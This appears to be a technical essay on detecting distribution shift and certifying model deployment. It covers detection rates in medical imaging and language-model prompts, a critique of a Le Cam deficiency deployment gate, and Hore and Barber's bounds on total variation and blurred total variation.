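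A gate with a score of 0.78 still has a high rate of false acceptance. Bar-Shalom and colleagues also report the share of shifted windows that pass when the threshold lets through 95% of unshifted ones. With ten images per window, 84% of shifted windows passed on ResNet50, and 80% and 56% on the other networks. With 50 images the figures were 17%, 15% and 25%, and with 1,000 they were 0.9%, 2% and 6%.

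A deployer would also need to set the alarm level from unshifted windows of the same size, as with SafeML. The detector's own significance test assumes no shortfall when nothing has changed, which is reasonable for a window of 1,000 images but not for one of ten. If half of all source images pass a threshold, fewer than five out of ten will pass it 38% of the time by chance. The detector's main version also detects only falls in confidence, so detecting a shift that makes the classifier overconfident requires a companion version that checks for rises.

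### Retinas, tumours and prompts

Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, used 130,486 photographs of the retina and simulated shifts by selecting subgroups of patients or images. The domain classifier, which had been weak on small samples in the 2019 benchmark, was the best method overall. For a shift towards lower image quality, it detected 14% of shifts with 10 test images, 47% with 50 and 81% with 100. An MMD test with a learned kernel detected 8%, 12% and 15%. Memory limits forced the MMD test to use smaller images, but this explains only part of the gap, because the domain classifier still detected 45% of shifts with 100 test images of the smaller size.

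Koch and colleagues had first trained the domain classifier on 1,000 other images from the source data and 1,000 from the target. Detecting a shift from 50 images therefore used 1,050 images from the target, which a clinic may not have when it decides whether to start using a model. Tests on the diagnostic model's outputs need no training images from the target.

Subtle shifts were much harder to detect. When all the target patients were women, the domain classifier needed 30,000 training images to reach a detection rate of 79% with 500 test images. That shift was nearly harmless, since the diagnostic model was about equally accurate for both sexes. Ethnicity mattered more, as the model caught between 50% and 79% of serious cases depending on the group. Shifts towards smaller groups were easy to detect, but a shift towards Latin American patients was hard to detect because they already made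 up most of the source data.

Even with large samples, detecting a shift doesn't establish whether it harms the model's performance. In *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, Guan and Zhou (2026) tested a model that detects tumours in microscope images, using batches of 5,000 images from two hospitals with unfamiliar scanners. At both hospitals, MMD was about 25 times its usual value for batches from the source. That usual value is too low because the source batches came from the same images that served as the reference, but the shifts were plainly large. The probability that the model ranks a random tumour image above a random normal one fell by about 0.25 at one hospital and rose slightly at the other. The Mahalanobis distance was twice as large at the hospital where the model did well.

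Guan and Zhou recommend monitoring the model's confidence as well. At the hospital where performance fell, the predicted probabilities had collapsed towards 0.5. Two hospitals are too few to establish how reliable that signal is.

The mismatch between distance and harm also appears in language models. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compared samples of 1,000 real prompts from different months, user groups and places. Its most sensitive measure, MAUVE, turns each prompt into a vector and scores how much two samples overlap, with values near 1 for similar samples. Random samples scored 0.96, compared with 0.61 across user groups, 0.54 across months and 0.05 across places. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the text, barely changed with these shifts, possibly because the models had been trained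 on so much text.

They then trained models on one set of prompts, tested them on another, and compared their answers with those of models trained on prompts that matched the test set. Another language model judged the answers. The mismatched models lost 44% of the comparisons when the prompts came from a different month and about 88% when they came from a different user group. A gate with a MAUVE threshold of 0.58 would have blocked deployment for the average change of month but allowed it for the average change of user group, which hurt performance far more.

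Text also raises the problem of what to count as a sample. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) applies Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests to a language model's uncertainty about each token (a word or part of a word). Across 80 combinations of model and dataset, 65% of the tests were significant, with samples of 50 to 10,000 tokens. The median distance was 0.10, which a standard test can be expected to detect only with at least about 370 tokens in each sample. That figure assumes the tokens are independent, but tokens in the same answer depend on one another, and 10,000 tokens may come from only a few dozen answers.

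## The 2025 proposal to refuse deployment when Le Cam deficiency is too large

*Le Cam Distortion* (Akdemir, 2025) proposes refusing deployment when Le Cam deficiency is too large. Deficiency measures how poorly data from one setting can simulate data from another. Unlike total variation distance (TV) and maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which are symmetric, it can change when the source and target are swapped. This matters because many real shifts have a direction. For example, blurring a sharp photograph removes detail that can't be fully recovered.

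### Experiments, kernels and deficiency

In this theory, an experiment is a family of distributions, one for each possible state of the world. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) defined it as a list of N distributions. Performing the experiment means observing a draw from one of them without knowing which. A road sensor is an experiment with two distributions, one for its readings on icy roads and one for dry roads. In image classification, the state can be the correct class, and the experiment then has one distribution of images per class.

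A Markov kernel is a rule that turns one observation into another, possibly with some randomness. Adding noise to an image and compressing it are both Markov kernels. The kernel's only input is the observation, so whether a road is icy or dry can affect the output only through what the sensor reported.

Blackwell studied two ways to compare experiments. One experiment is "more informative" than another if, in every decision problem with bounded losses, any expected loss achievable with the other is also achievable with it. It is "sufficient" for the other if some Markov kernel turns its observations into ones with the other's distribution in every state. Blackwell proved that a sufficient experiment is always more informative, and that the converse holds when there are two states. Sherman and Stein extended the converse to more states for experiments with finitely many outcomes. *Equivalent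 Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) removed the restriction to finitely many outcomes.

Exact simulation is a lot to ask, so Lucien Le Cam introduced a measure of how close a simulation can get. Torgersen, in *Monotone Likelihood, Powerfunction Diagrams and Selection*, dates it to 1964. If experiment E has distributions P_θ and experiment F has distributions Q_θ, where θ is the state, the deficiency of E relative to F is

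δ(E, F) = inf over kernels K of sup over states θ of TV(KP_θ, Q_θ).

Here KP_θ is the distribution of the simulated observations, and "inf" (infimum) is the smallest value, or the limit that the values approach. Each kernel has a worst-case error, which is its error in the state where the simulation is worst. The deficiency is the smallest of these worst-case errors across all kernels, and it lies between 0 and 1. *Complementary Information Sources* (2026) describes it as how well a decision maker who sees one signal can imitate one who sees another.

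Deficiency also measures how much losses can increase. *Simultaneous Reconstruction of Shuffled Histograms from a Retained Statistic* (Shvets, 2026) studies what happens when an analyst keeps only a summary of the data. The summary's deficiency is the largest resulting increase in the best achievable average loss, over all decision problems with losses from 0 to 1 and all prior probabilities for the states.

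### Why deficiency has a direction

Suppose a new road sensor is right 95% of the time on both icy and dry roads, while a worn one is right 80% of the time. An engineer can imitate the worn sensor by reversing one in six of the new sensor's readings at random, since

0.95 × 5/6 + 0.05 × 1/6 = 0.80.

The deficiency of the new sensor relative to the worn one is therefore 0.

In the opposite direction, let a be the probability that the kernel reports ice after the worn sensor reads "ice", and b the probability that it reports ice after a "dry" reading. The simulated sensor then reports ice with probability 0.8a + 0.2b on icy roads and 0.2a + 0.8b on dry roads. The gap between these is 0.6 × (a − b), which is at most 0.6. For the new sensor the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, a gap of 0.9. The simulation errors on icy and dry roads must therefore add up to at least 0.3, so the larger is at least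 0.15. Passing on the worn sensor's readings unchanged gives an error of 0.15 on both kinds of road, so the deficiency is 0.15. This is also the difference between the sensors' error rates, 20% and 5%.

The same holds for measurements on a continuous scale. An engineer can make a sensor whose errors are normal with variance 1 behave like one with variance 25 by adding independent normal noise with variance 24. Torgersen describes a criterion that Boll gave in 1955 for experiments that measure a quantity plus noise. One such experiment is at least as informative as another if the second's noise equals the first's plus independent noise.

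Deficiency can be very strict because it covers every bounded decision problem, including many that no deployer will ever face. Le Cam's *On the Information Contained in Additional Observations* (1974) compared m observations with m + 1. When the unknown state has infinitely many dimensions, the deficiency can stay above a fixed positive level however large m is, so even a million observations may not be enough to imitate a million and one. Torgersen notes that decision problems of no practical interest can spoil an overall comparison, and *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) lists several alternative orderings that consider only some decision problems.

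### The gate

Akdemir's paper is mainly an argument against training models to find features whose distributions match in the source and target data, a common way of adapting models to new data. If the target is a noisier version of the source, this alignment may throw away information from the source. Akdemir instead learns a kernel that turns source data into imitation target data, then trains the model on the imitations, which keep their correct labels.

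The proposal to refuse deployment appears in a passage on the method's limitations. Under the proposal, the developer should use a simple simulator in deployment, such as one that can only blur and add noise. If the Le Cam deficiency exceeds a safe level, the developer should flag the new domain as out of distribution and refuse deployment. More flexible simulators, such as large neural networks, are for research, and a person has to validate any model that relies on them before it is deployed.

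Akdemir also warns that if a small batch or sample prevents the estimate from converging, the resulting certificate of safety is "vacuous". Akdemir adds that medical imaging and rare-disease genomics often have fewer than 1,000 samples, and that with so few, learning even a simple simulator may be unstable.

An estimate that hasn't converged is not an upper bound, and if it is too small, the gate will permit a harmful deployment. This is worse than having a valid upper bound that is too large to permit any deployment, because such a bound leads only to false refusals.

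The paper doesn't give a value for the safe level or test the gate in any experiment. Its public record lists a single version, from 29 December 2025.

### What the transfer theorem compares

Akdemir justifies the rule with a transfer theorem. It states that if δ(source, target) is at most ε and losses lie between 0 and B, the best achievable risks in the source and target differ by at most Bε. Risk here means expected loss in the worst state.

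The theorem is wrong as stated, because its proof covers only one direction. Given any decision rule for target data, one can take a source observation, turn it into imitation target data and apply the rule. This costs at most Bε more than using the rule on real target data. Hence

best source risk ≤ best target risk + Bε.

Under this argument, the target risk can still be far higher than the source risk. The two road sensors are a counterexample to the two-sided version. The deficiency of the new sensor relative to the worn one is 0, so the two-sided version implies that their best risks are equal, but they are 5% and 20%. A companion paper on computation, *Approximate Computation via Le Cam Simulability* (Akdemir, 2025), gives a one-sided version of the theorem with the correct direction.

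A gate based on δ(source, target) can therefore permit deployment even when the target images carry no information about the scene. Suppose someone paints over the camera lens, so that every target image is random noise whatever the camera is pointed at. A kernel that ignores the source image and outputs random noise simulates the target images perfectly, so the deficiency is 0 and the gate permits deployment at any threshold.

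The deficiency in the opposite direction does limit the target risk:

best target risk ≤ best source risk + B × δ(target, source).

For the sensors this gives 5% + 15% = 20%, which is exact. But it still concerns the best possible rule for the target. A hospital or carmaker wants to know about the model it is about to use, which may be much worse.

### A bound for one fixed model

A useful bound for a fixed model follows from the same inequality that links TV to loss, with simulated target data taking the place of the source. Let f be the model and K any kernel the developer has chosen. For a state θ, the model's expected loss on real target data is an average over Q_θ, and its expected loss on simulated data is an average over KP_θ. The loss lies between 0 and B, so the two averages differ by at most B × TV(KP_θ, Q_θ). Therefore

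target loss ≤ loss on simulated target data + B × simulation error,

where the simulation error is the largest TV(KP_θ, Q_θ) over all states. If the state is the correct class, the bound holds for each class separately. It also holds for the overall average, provided that the developer weights the classes by how common they are in the target.

Suppose the developer's simulator reverses one in ten of the new sensor's readings, when the correct rate is one in six. The simulated readings are correct 86% of the time. A model that repeats the reading has an error rate of 14% on simulated data, and the simulation error is 0.86 − 0.80 = 0.06. The bound is 14% + 6% = 20%, which is the model's true error rate with the worn sensor.

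This works with any kernel, as long as the developer knows its simulation error. It also works for the painted lens, where the simulation error is still 0 but the model does badly on simulated noise, because the bound includes that loss.

The bound shows how to choose the missing threshold as well. If the deployer will tolerate a loss of T, the simulation error must be at most

(T − loss on simulated data) / B.

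If a model has a 6% error rate on simulated data and the tolerance is 10%, the simulation error can be at most 0.04. If the model's error rate on simulated data is above 10%, this bound can't justify deploying it, even if the simulation is perfect. The safe level of deficiency therefore depends on the model and the task.

The first term is fairly easy to estimate because the developer has labelled source data and can run them through the simulator. The simulation error is harder to estimate because it concerns real target data, which are often a small sample without labels.

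### Results on images, sensors and control

Akdemir's image experiment shows why the decision has to include the loss on simulated data. The source data were the CIFAR-10 photographs, and the target data were the standard test images with blur and noise added. Akdemir compared a model trained only on sharp images with one that used a simulator of blur and noise and one that used CycleGAN, a neural network that translates images in both directions between two sets.

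| Method | Accuracy on sharp images | Accuracy on degraded images |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp images only | 81.0% | 17.5% |
| CycleGAN | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Akdemir's simulator | 81.2% | 26.5% |

Degrading an image applies a Markov kernel to it, so the true deficiency of the sharp images relative to the degraded ones is 0. A gate that measured this deficiency exactly would have allowed all three models to be deployed at any threshold, even though the one trained with Akdemir's simulator misclassified 73.5% of the degraded images.

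Akdemir emphasises that this model kept its accuracy on sharp images and calls its lower accuracy on degraded ones "the price of safety". Accuracy on sharp images matters if a single model has to handle both kinds. A developer who can tell which camera an image came from could keep the original model for sharp images, and would then care only about the last column.

The simulator learned a blur of 0.43 and noise of 0.12, close to the true values of 0.50 and 0.10, so something else must explain the low accuracy. Akdemir attributes it to compression and downsampling, which the simulator didn't include, but the description of the experiment mentions only blur and noise. The bound can be used to check such explanations. For example, if the model had classified 70% of the simulated images correctly, the simulation error would have to be at least 0.70 − 0.265 = 0.435, even though blur and noise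 were estimated well.

A second experiment used artificial data with 20 normally distributed measurements, one of which had a variance of 1 in the source and 25 in the target, according to an appendix. The simulator should therefore have learned to add noise with a standard deviation of √24, or about 4.9, but it learned 1.67. This gives the simulated measurement a standard deviation of about 1.95, compared with 5 for the real one. The TV between those two normal distributions is 0.43, so the bound would have to add 43 percentage points to a model's error rate. A model tested on the simulated data would face far less noise than in use, so the estimate errs in the dangerous direction for a safety gate, although Akdemir calls it conservative.

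The result also does little to support the argument against alignment. The mean squared error on noisy data was 12.17 for the model trained only on clean data, 5.17 with the simulator and 1.94 with the alignment method. On clean data, the three errors were nearly equal, at 1.34, 1.36 and 1.40.

The same appendix claims that the deficiency in the opposite direction, from noisy to clean, is at least 8.49. A TV can't exceed 1, so the formula behind this figure must be wrong. The deficiency is at most 0.38. Akdemir limits the true value of each measurement to between −1 and 1, so a kernel can leave the other 19 measurements alone and replace the noisy one with a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The error is largest when the true value is −1 or 1, because the means of the clean and replacement distributions then differ by one standard deviation, which gives a TV of 0.38.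 Nobody can undo the noise, but a threshold based on the appendix's formula would be meaningless.

The simulator did better in small control problems, where an agent has to keep a point near zero using noisy measurements of its position. In two dimensions it learned noise levels of 0.15 and 2.09, against true values of 0.1 and 2.0. The agent trained on simulated measurements scored −61.65 on the noisy target, compared with −166.92 for one trained on clean measurements and −1,789 for one trained by alignment (higher is better). In a harder task with a simulated hopping robot and a limited training budget, the agent trained with the simulator did worst, scoring 37 against 157 for the aligned agent and 959 for the one trained on clean data. Learning a simulator evidently helps when the noise is simple and has few parameters. But these experiments measure how well the trained agents perform,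 and a gate also needs a reliable estimate of the remaining simulation error.

### MMD in place of TV

The definition of deficiency uses TV, but Akdemir's implementation measures simulation error by MMD with a Gaussian kernel (the similarity function, not the Markov kernel). MMD can be close to zero when TV is at its maximum. Suppose one thermometer always reads 20.00 and another always reads 20.01. The distributions share no outcomes, so the TV is 1, but the MMD with the Gaussian kernel exp(−(x − y)²/2) is 0.01. A model that relied on the last digit could be right on every reading from the first thermometer and wrong on every reading from the second.

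Akdemir found a less artificial case, in which one distribution had a single peak and the other had two, but both had the same mean and variance. The TV between them was about 0.40, but MMD with a wide kernel was close to zero, so relying on it would have meant certifying them as equivalent.

A very wide Gaussian kernel mostly compares means, then variances, and gives rapidly decreasing weight to finer features of the shape. For example, suppose the source is a standard normal distribution and the target is an equal mixture of two normal distributions centred at −0.95 and 0.95, each with a standard deviation of 0.32. Both source and target have mean 0 and variance close to 1, and the TV between them is 0.41. With a kernel width of 0.5, the MMD is 0.31, which a test would easily detect with 100 points from each distribution. With a width of 5, the MMD is 0.001. The gate would then have to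 estimate a squared MMD of about 0.000001, but the estimate from 1,000 points from each distribution has a standard deviation of about 0.0001, a hundred times as large.

In Akdemir's test, the shift in this example became detectable with a narrower kernel, of width 0.1. But narrow kernels lose statistical power quickly as the number of dimensions grows, so no width is reliable for every shift.

With a Gaussian kernel, MMD is never more than 1.41 times the TV, so a true MMD of 0.30 proves that the TV is at least 0.21, but a small MMD can occur even when the TV is large. A large MMD with a small sampling error is therefore good evidence against a simulator, while a small one doesn't establish that the simulator is accurate. In another of Akdemir's checks, the true deficiency was 0 and the estimated MMD was 0.0546, which Akdemir counted as approximately zero. Without a conversion from MMD to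 TV, nobody can say how large the simulation error could be at that MMD.

Replacing MMD with a direct estimate of TV wouldn't solve the problem, because for continuous data no general method can give a useful upper bound on TV from samples.

### Swapped classes

Deficiency compares the simulated and real distributions within each class, but Akdemir's method fits the simulator to unlabelled target data, which reveal only the mixture of all classes. Even a perfect comparison of the inputs would therefore not show whether each class is simulated correctly.

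Suppose a factory bottles two products in equal numbers, with red caps on one and blue caps on the other, and a model identifies the product from the colour of the cap. The factory then swaps the colours. Half the bottles still have red caps and half have blue, so unlabelled photographs look the same as before, but every prediction is now wrong.

A simulator that changes nothing matches the new mixture perfectly. The model makes no errors on the simulated data and the apparent simulation error is 0, so a developer who put these figures into the bound would conclude that the model's error rate is 0%, when it is actually 100%. Within each product, the total variation distance between simulated and real photographs is 1. Only labels could have shown this, and checking the contents of a few bottles would have been enough.

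Knowing the true deficiency wouldn't help either. A kernel that recolours red caps blue and blue caps red reproduces the new photographs exactly for both products, so the deficiency is 0. This is correct in Le Cam's sense, because the caps are as informative as before and a new model could use them equally well. Akdemir suggests that if a simulator has to flip labels, the danger would show up as a large deficiency or a penalty for complexity. Here the deficiency is 0, and the developer would never need the complex simulator that attracts the penalty, because doing nothing already fits the unlabelled photographs.

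Less extreme versions of the problem are harder to notice. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) constructs a family of targets in which the input x is always uniform between 0 and 1, and the probability of one of two classes is

1/2 + a × (1/2 − x).

The number a can be anything between −1 and 1. If a is 0.5, the class has a probability of 75% at x = 0 and 25% at x = 1, and if a is −0.5, these are reversed. Both classes are equally common overall for every value of a, so even unlimited unlabelled inputs and knowledge of the class frequencies wouldn't distinguish the targets. Labels can distinguish them, but it takes many when the targets are similar. The paper uses this family to show that the number of labels needed to locate a cut-off in one class to within ε grows in proportion to 1/ε².

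Unlabelled data are more useful if the developer has good reason to think that the change affects every class in the same simple way. For example, a lens slightly out of focus blurs cats and dogs alike, and the developer may be able to estimate the amount of blur from unlabelled images. The developer could also photograph the same scenes with both cameras to see what the new one does to each class. The evidence that the classes haven't swapped then comes from knowing how the camera works or from the paired photographs, not from a small MMD.

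### Simulators that are too simple

The choice of simulator can also cause false refusals. Deficiency is the error of the best possible kernel, so a developer who searches only some kernels can overestimate it. Akdemir's companion paper makes this point about kernels that a computer can run in a reasonable time, whose smallest error may be much larger than the deficiency.

Suppose the new camera stores images in a compressed format. A simulator that only blurs and adds noise won't reproduce the pixel patterns that compression leaves, so the TV between simulated and real images could be close to 1 even if compression doesn't change any predictions. The bound for a fixed model would still be valid but useless, and a gate based on TV would refuse deployment.

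Changes in class frequencies can have a similar effect on an estimate from unlabelled data. When a flu season makes flu more common, a simulator that leaves the source data unchanged still reproduces each class perfectly, but it looks poor when the mixtures of classes are compared. The developer can correct for this by reweighting the source classes, but must know or estimate how common each class is in the target.

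A more flexible simulator can reproduce compression and many other changes, but it also has more ways to match the mixture while getting the classes wrong. Akdemir's advice to use simple simulators in deployment is therefore sensible. However, a restricted simulator raises the estimated deficiency, while MMD and the missing labels can lower it. Without further information, the gate's estimate is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true deficiency.

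### Using a simulator without trusting it

Robotics has the same problem when engineers use simulated trials to certify a robot for real use. Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, describe an earlier method by Vincent and colleagues that has the same form as the bound for a fixed model. The method adds an allowance for the gap between simulation and reality to the robot's performance in simulation. The certificate is valid only if the assumed gap is at least as large as the real one, but assuming a larger gap makes the certificate looser.

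Chen and Weng's alternative requires no assumption about the gap. It works like the martingale monitors for vehicles, except that the gambler bets against each possible value of the robot's true success rate. Before each real trial, a collection of simulators sets the size of the bet, which is settled only by the real outcome. The certificate is the range of values that have not been ruled out, and by Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever excludes the true value is at most 5%.

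The certificate remains valid even if a poor simulator leads to bad bets, but its range is wider than with a good simulator. In tests with 30 real trials or fewer, the certificates were about 32% narrower than those from existing methods. However, the method requires someone to run real trials and record whether each one succeeded. Akdemir's gate is meant to work without such labelled target data.

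## Certifying that two distributions are similar

The three-outcome rule permits use only when an upper confidence bound on the divergence is within the deployer's tolerance. A bound that low is a similarity certificate. Hore and Barber studied bounds computed from two samples without assumptions about the distributions. They proved that for total variation distance (TV) and continuous measurements, every valid bound of this kind is nearly always useless.

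### Why TV has no useful upper bound

Suppose a method takes n independent observations from the source and m from the target, and returns an upper bound on the TV between them. Suppose also that the bound is correct with probability at least 1 − α for every possible pair of distributions. Then, unless some single value has a positive probability under both distributions,

probability that the bound equals 1 ≥ 1 − α.

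Continuous distributions meet this condition because each exact value has probability zero. The theorem holds for one measurement or thousands, at any sample size, and even when source and target are identical.

The proof replaces the source with a pool of N values drawn from it, where N is huge and each value has probability 1/N. The TV between this pool and the target is 1, because a draw from the pool is always in the pool and a draw from the target has probability zero of being in it. A valid bound must therefore equal 1 with probability at least 1 − α when its first sample comes from the pool.

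A sample of n values from the pool of N looks like a sample from the source unless the same pool member is drawn twice. The probability of a repeat is at most n(n − 1)/(2N), which is 0.12% for 50 draws from a pool of a million. The method therefore has to return 1 almost as often for the source as for the pool, and the difference shrinks to zero as the pool grows.

If a gate keeps false acceptances within 5% for all continuous distributions, and its tolerance is below 1, it can therefore permit use at most 5% of the time, even when nothing has changed. Permitting 5% of deployments at random, without using the data, would do equally well.

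The pool has a familiar counterpart in machine learning. Suppose a model has memorised a million training images and guesses on all others. It is always right on fifty images from the training set and mostly wrong on fifty new ones, but comparing the two samples can't reveal the problem because the images look alike. Developers detect it by testing the model on images it has never seen.

### Finite categories

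Computers store measurements to a limited number of digits, so real data are never exactly continuous. With a finite number K of possible outcomes, the theorem no longer applies and useful upper bounds exist, but they can require very large samples. Hore and Barber cite earlier results that estimating TV consistently takes well over K/log K samples from each distribution. The easier task of distinguishing a TV of 0 from one above a fixed level still takes at least on the order of K^(2/3) samples.

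The table applies these rates to records made up of yes/no facts. The rates leave out constant factors, so the numbers are only orders of magnitude.

| Yes/no facts per record | Possible records (K) | To distinguish equal from different | To estimate TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 100 | 150 |
| 20 | 1 million | 10,000 | 76,000 |
| 30 | 1 billion | 1 million | 52 million |

A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 256^3072 possible values, so it is effectively continuous. TV can be hard to compute even when both distributions are fully known. Bhattacharyya, Meel and colleagues (2023) proved in *On Approximating Total Variation Distance* that computing it exactly for two distributions over independent yes/no features is as hard as a class of counting problems with no known efficient algorithm.

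### Proving a shift is easier

Lower bounds on TV don't have this problem, because the difference in probability for any one event is a lower bound. An engineer might decide in advance to check how often an image is mostly dark. If 5% of 50 source images and 60% of 50 target images are mostly dark, the observed difference is 0.55. Subtracting a 95% margin of 0.24 for sampling error gives a lower bound on TV of about 0.30.

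That is enough to refuse deployment if the tolerance is 0.10. Permitting deployment would require evidence about every event, including ones such as "the image is in this particular pool of a million". Under the three-outcome rule, a gate based on TV can therefore return "refuse" or "undecided", but it almost never returns "permit" for continuous data.

### Blurring both samples

Hore and Barber propose a weaker distance that does have useful upper bounds. Add independent random noise to every source value and every target value, using the same noise distribution for both, and take the TV between the results. They call this the blurred TV:

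blurred TV(P, Q) = TV(distribution of X + hξ, distribution of Y + hξ′),

where X comes from the source P, Y comes from the target Q, ξ and ξ′ are independent draws from the noise distribution, and h sets the amount of noise. With normal noise, h is its standard deviation.

Blurred TV is never larger than TV. It approaches TV as the noise shrinks to zero, and approaches 0 as the noise grows. For normal noise, it decreases steadily as the noise grows, and at any fixed h it is zero only if the two distributions are equal. In an example from Hore and Barber, two normal distributions with variance 1 and means 2 apart have a TV of 0.68. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 reduces this to 0.52, and a standard deviation of 3 reduces it to 0.25.

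The argument about the pool fails once noise is added to the values. A pool of a million separate values becomes a million overlapping bumps, and their sum is close to the source with the same noise added. Checking whether a value is in the pool no longer distinguishes the pool from the source, because noise moves every value off its exact position.

Blurring also hides some real differences. With noise of 0.1 degrees, the thermometers that always read 20.00 and 20.01 have a blurred TV of only 0.04, although their unblurred TV is 1. A certificate based on blurred TV, like one based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), would not protect a model that relied on the last digit.

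Blurred TV limits how much the probability of any event observed after adding the noise can change. A developer can use this by adding noise from the same distribution to each input before the model receives it. If the blurred TV is at most 0.05, the share of inputs that the model assigns to any class changes by at most five percentage points. The share of wrong answers can still change more, because it also depends on the labels.

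### The certificate and its sample size

To estimate blurred TV, one places a bump of noise around each observation, averages the bumps within each sample, and calculates the TV between the two averages. The upper bound is

estimate + √( (log(1/α)/2) × (1/n + 1/m) ),

where the logarithm is natural. The bound is correct with probability at least 1 − α for any distributions, any number of dimensions and any sample sizes.

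This works for two reasons. First, the estimate is, on average, at least as large as the true blurred TV. For any fixed event, the observed difference between the samples on average equals the true difference, but the estimate uses the event with the largest observed difference, which can only raise the average. Second, replacing one source observation changes the estimate by at most 1/n, and replacing one target observation changes it by at most 1/m. McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far such a stable quantity is likely to stray from its average, then gives the square-root margin.

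| Observations in each sample | Margin at 95% confidence | Margin if the source sample is unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| 200 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.055 | 0.04 |

Even if the estimate were zero, certifying that the blurred TV is at most 0.05 would take about 1,200 observations on each side, and certifying that it is at most 0.10 would take about 300. A lender or hospital with an almost unlimited source sample would still need about 600 target observations for the first bound and 150 for the second. The observations must also be independent, unlike consecutive video frames.

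The same reasoning gives a certificate for binned data, with no noise. The estimate is the TV between the observed bin shares, and the margin doesn't change. If a lender sorts applicants into ten equal score bins and the population is stable, the bound averages about 0.11 with 1,000 applicants in each sample and about 0.03 with 10,000. A lender with 10,000 applicants a month can therefore show that its binned scores have barely moved. Neither a low stability index nor a test that fails to reject equality establishes this by itself. The certificate doesn't cover changes within a bin or changes in applicants' attributes that leave their scores unchanged.

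### The estimate is too high

In practice the estimate is never zero, because two samples from the same population differ. For example, a measurement might have the same standard normal distribution in source and target, with 50 observations in each sample. By a rough calculation, the estimated blurred TV then averages 0.27 when the noise is 0.1 standard deviations of the measurement, and 0.10 when it is 0.5. Adding the margin gives upper bounds that average 0.52 and 0.35, although the true value is 0.

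This upward bias raises the required sample sizes well above 1,200. For the average bound to fall to 0.05 when nothing has changed, this example needs about 2,500 observations in each sample with the larger noise and 5,600 with the smaller.

Hore and Barber show that the bias is, on average, no larger than the distance between two halves of the source sample plus the distance between two halves of the target sample. A deployer can compute both distances, but subtracting them from the upper bound would make the bound invalid, because the bias may be smaller than their sum. For example, when the two distributions hardly overlap, the estimated and true distances are both close to 1, so there is almost no bias to subtract.

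The lower bound on blurred TV does subtract them, along with a margin about three times as large as before. With 50 observations in each sample, that margin is 0.74, so the estimate must be close to 1 for the lower bound to exceed a tolerance of 0.10. With small samples, a single event chosen in advance is a much better basis for refusing deployment.

The exact estimate also takes a lot of computation, so Hore and Barber approximate it by simulation and widen the bound to allow for the simulation error. With 50 observations on each side and 10,000 simulated points, their margin rises from 0.24 to 0.29. Most of the increase comes from dividing the 5% error allowance equally between sampling and simulation.

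### Choosing the blur

The bound is valid only if the deployer fixes the amount of noise without looking at the data used to compute the bound. The deployer can choose the noise with half of the data and compute the bound with the other half, which raises the margin by about 40%. Alternatively, the deployer can use a version of the bound that holds for every amount of noise at once. With this version, the margin is about 0.39 for 50 observations on each side and 0.10 for 1,000.

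For this second version, Hore and Barber suggest pooling the two samples, splitting them at random into two groups, and calculating the bound for those groups at different noise levels. Both groups represent the same population, so the result shows how low the bound can go when there is no shift. The deployer then picks the lowest noise level that brings the bound within the tolerance.

This method finds how much noise a certificate requires, which may be far more than is acceptable for the application. With enough noise, any two bounded datasets look alike. Setting the noise level to the largest difference between inputs that certainly doesn't matter, such as the typical gap between repeated measurements of the same thing, would be safer. If the bound at that level is too high, the result should be "undecided".

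The certificate also depends on the features' units, because the noise has the same size in every direction. If income is in dollars and age is in years, noise of 1 blurs ages slightly and incomes hardly at all. The developer has to rescale the features first, and the choice of scale determines which shifts the certificate can miss.

If the densities are assumed to be smooth, a bound on blurred TV also gives a bound on TV. Hore and Barber show that the two differ by at most the amount of noise, h, multiplied by how steeply the densities rise and fall. For one measurement with single-peaked densities no taller than a standard normal's, the difference is at most 0.64h. If h is 0.1 and the bound on blurred TV is 0.12, the TV is at most about 0.18. However, the samples can't confirm that the densities are smooth, because a finite pool violates this assumption completely and produces the same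 data.

Hore and Barber also give a bound whose margin shrinks as the noise grows, but it includes a constant that makes it unsuitable for small samples. At 95% confidence, this constant adds about 32 divided by the smaller sample size to the margin, or 0.63 for 50 observations. The simple bound has a margin of 0.24 in that case, so it is better at every noise level.

### Many dimensions

Points in many dimensions tend to be far apart, so their bumps of noise may not overlap enough to resemble a smooth population. Hore and Barber prove that this limits every valid upper bound on blurred TV, not only their own. Their theorem covers distributions inside a ball of radius 1 whose density is at most a fixed multiple of the uniform density. Let n be the smaller sample size and d the number of dimensions. With normal noise, any valid bound is nearly always close to 1 if h is below a constant times

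- 1/(n^(2/d) × √d), when d is at most a constant times log n;
- 1/√(log n), when d is larger.

In one dimension, the first expression is 1/n², or one millionth for 1,000 observations, so the theorem applies to almost no realistic amount of noise. In high dimensions, collecting more data hardly helps, because going from 1,000 to a million observations only reduces 1/√(log n) from 0.38 to 0.27.

Suppose source and target are both uniform on the unit ball in 700 dimensions, with 1,000 observations from each, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.038 in every direction. The noise vector then has a typical length of about 1, the radius of the ball. Even with this much noise, by the constants in the proof, any valid 95% upper bound on the distance is at least 0.9 with probability at least 85%, although the true distance is 0.

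With much more noise, the certificate becomes worthless because it holds for any two distributions on the ball. Their blurred TV is at most 0.80/h, so noise with a standard deviation of h = 16 guarantees a value of at most 0.05 before anyone collects data, even if one distribution consists of cat photos and the other of X-rays.

Real data are often less spread out than this. If both distributions lie on a flat k-dimensional surface inside the larger space, blurred TV is exactly what it would be if one measured only the k coordinates along that surface. The estimate from samples has the same property, so the difficulty depends on k and not on the number of recorded features. If the data lie near the surface but not on it, the two values differ by at most

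(average distance of source points from the surface + average distance of target points) / (2.5h).

For average distances of 0.01 and noise of 0.1, that is 0.08.

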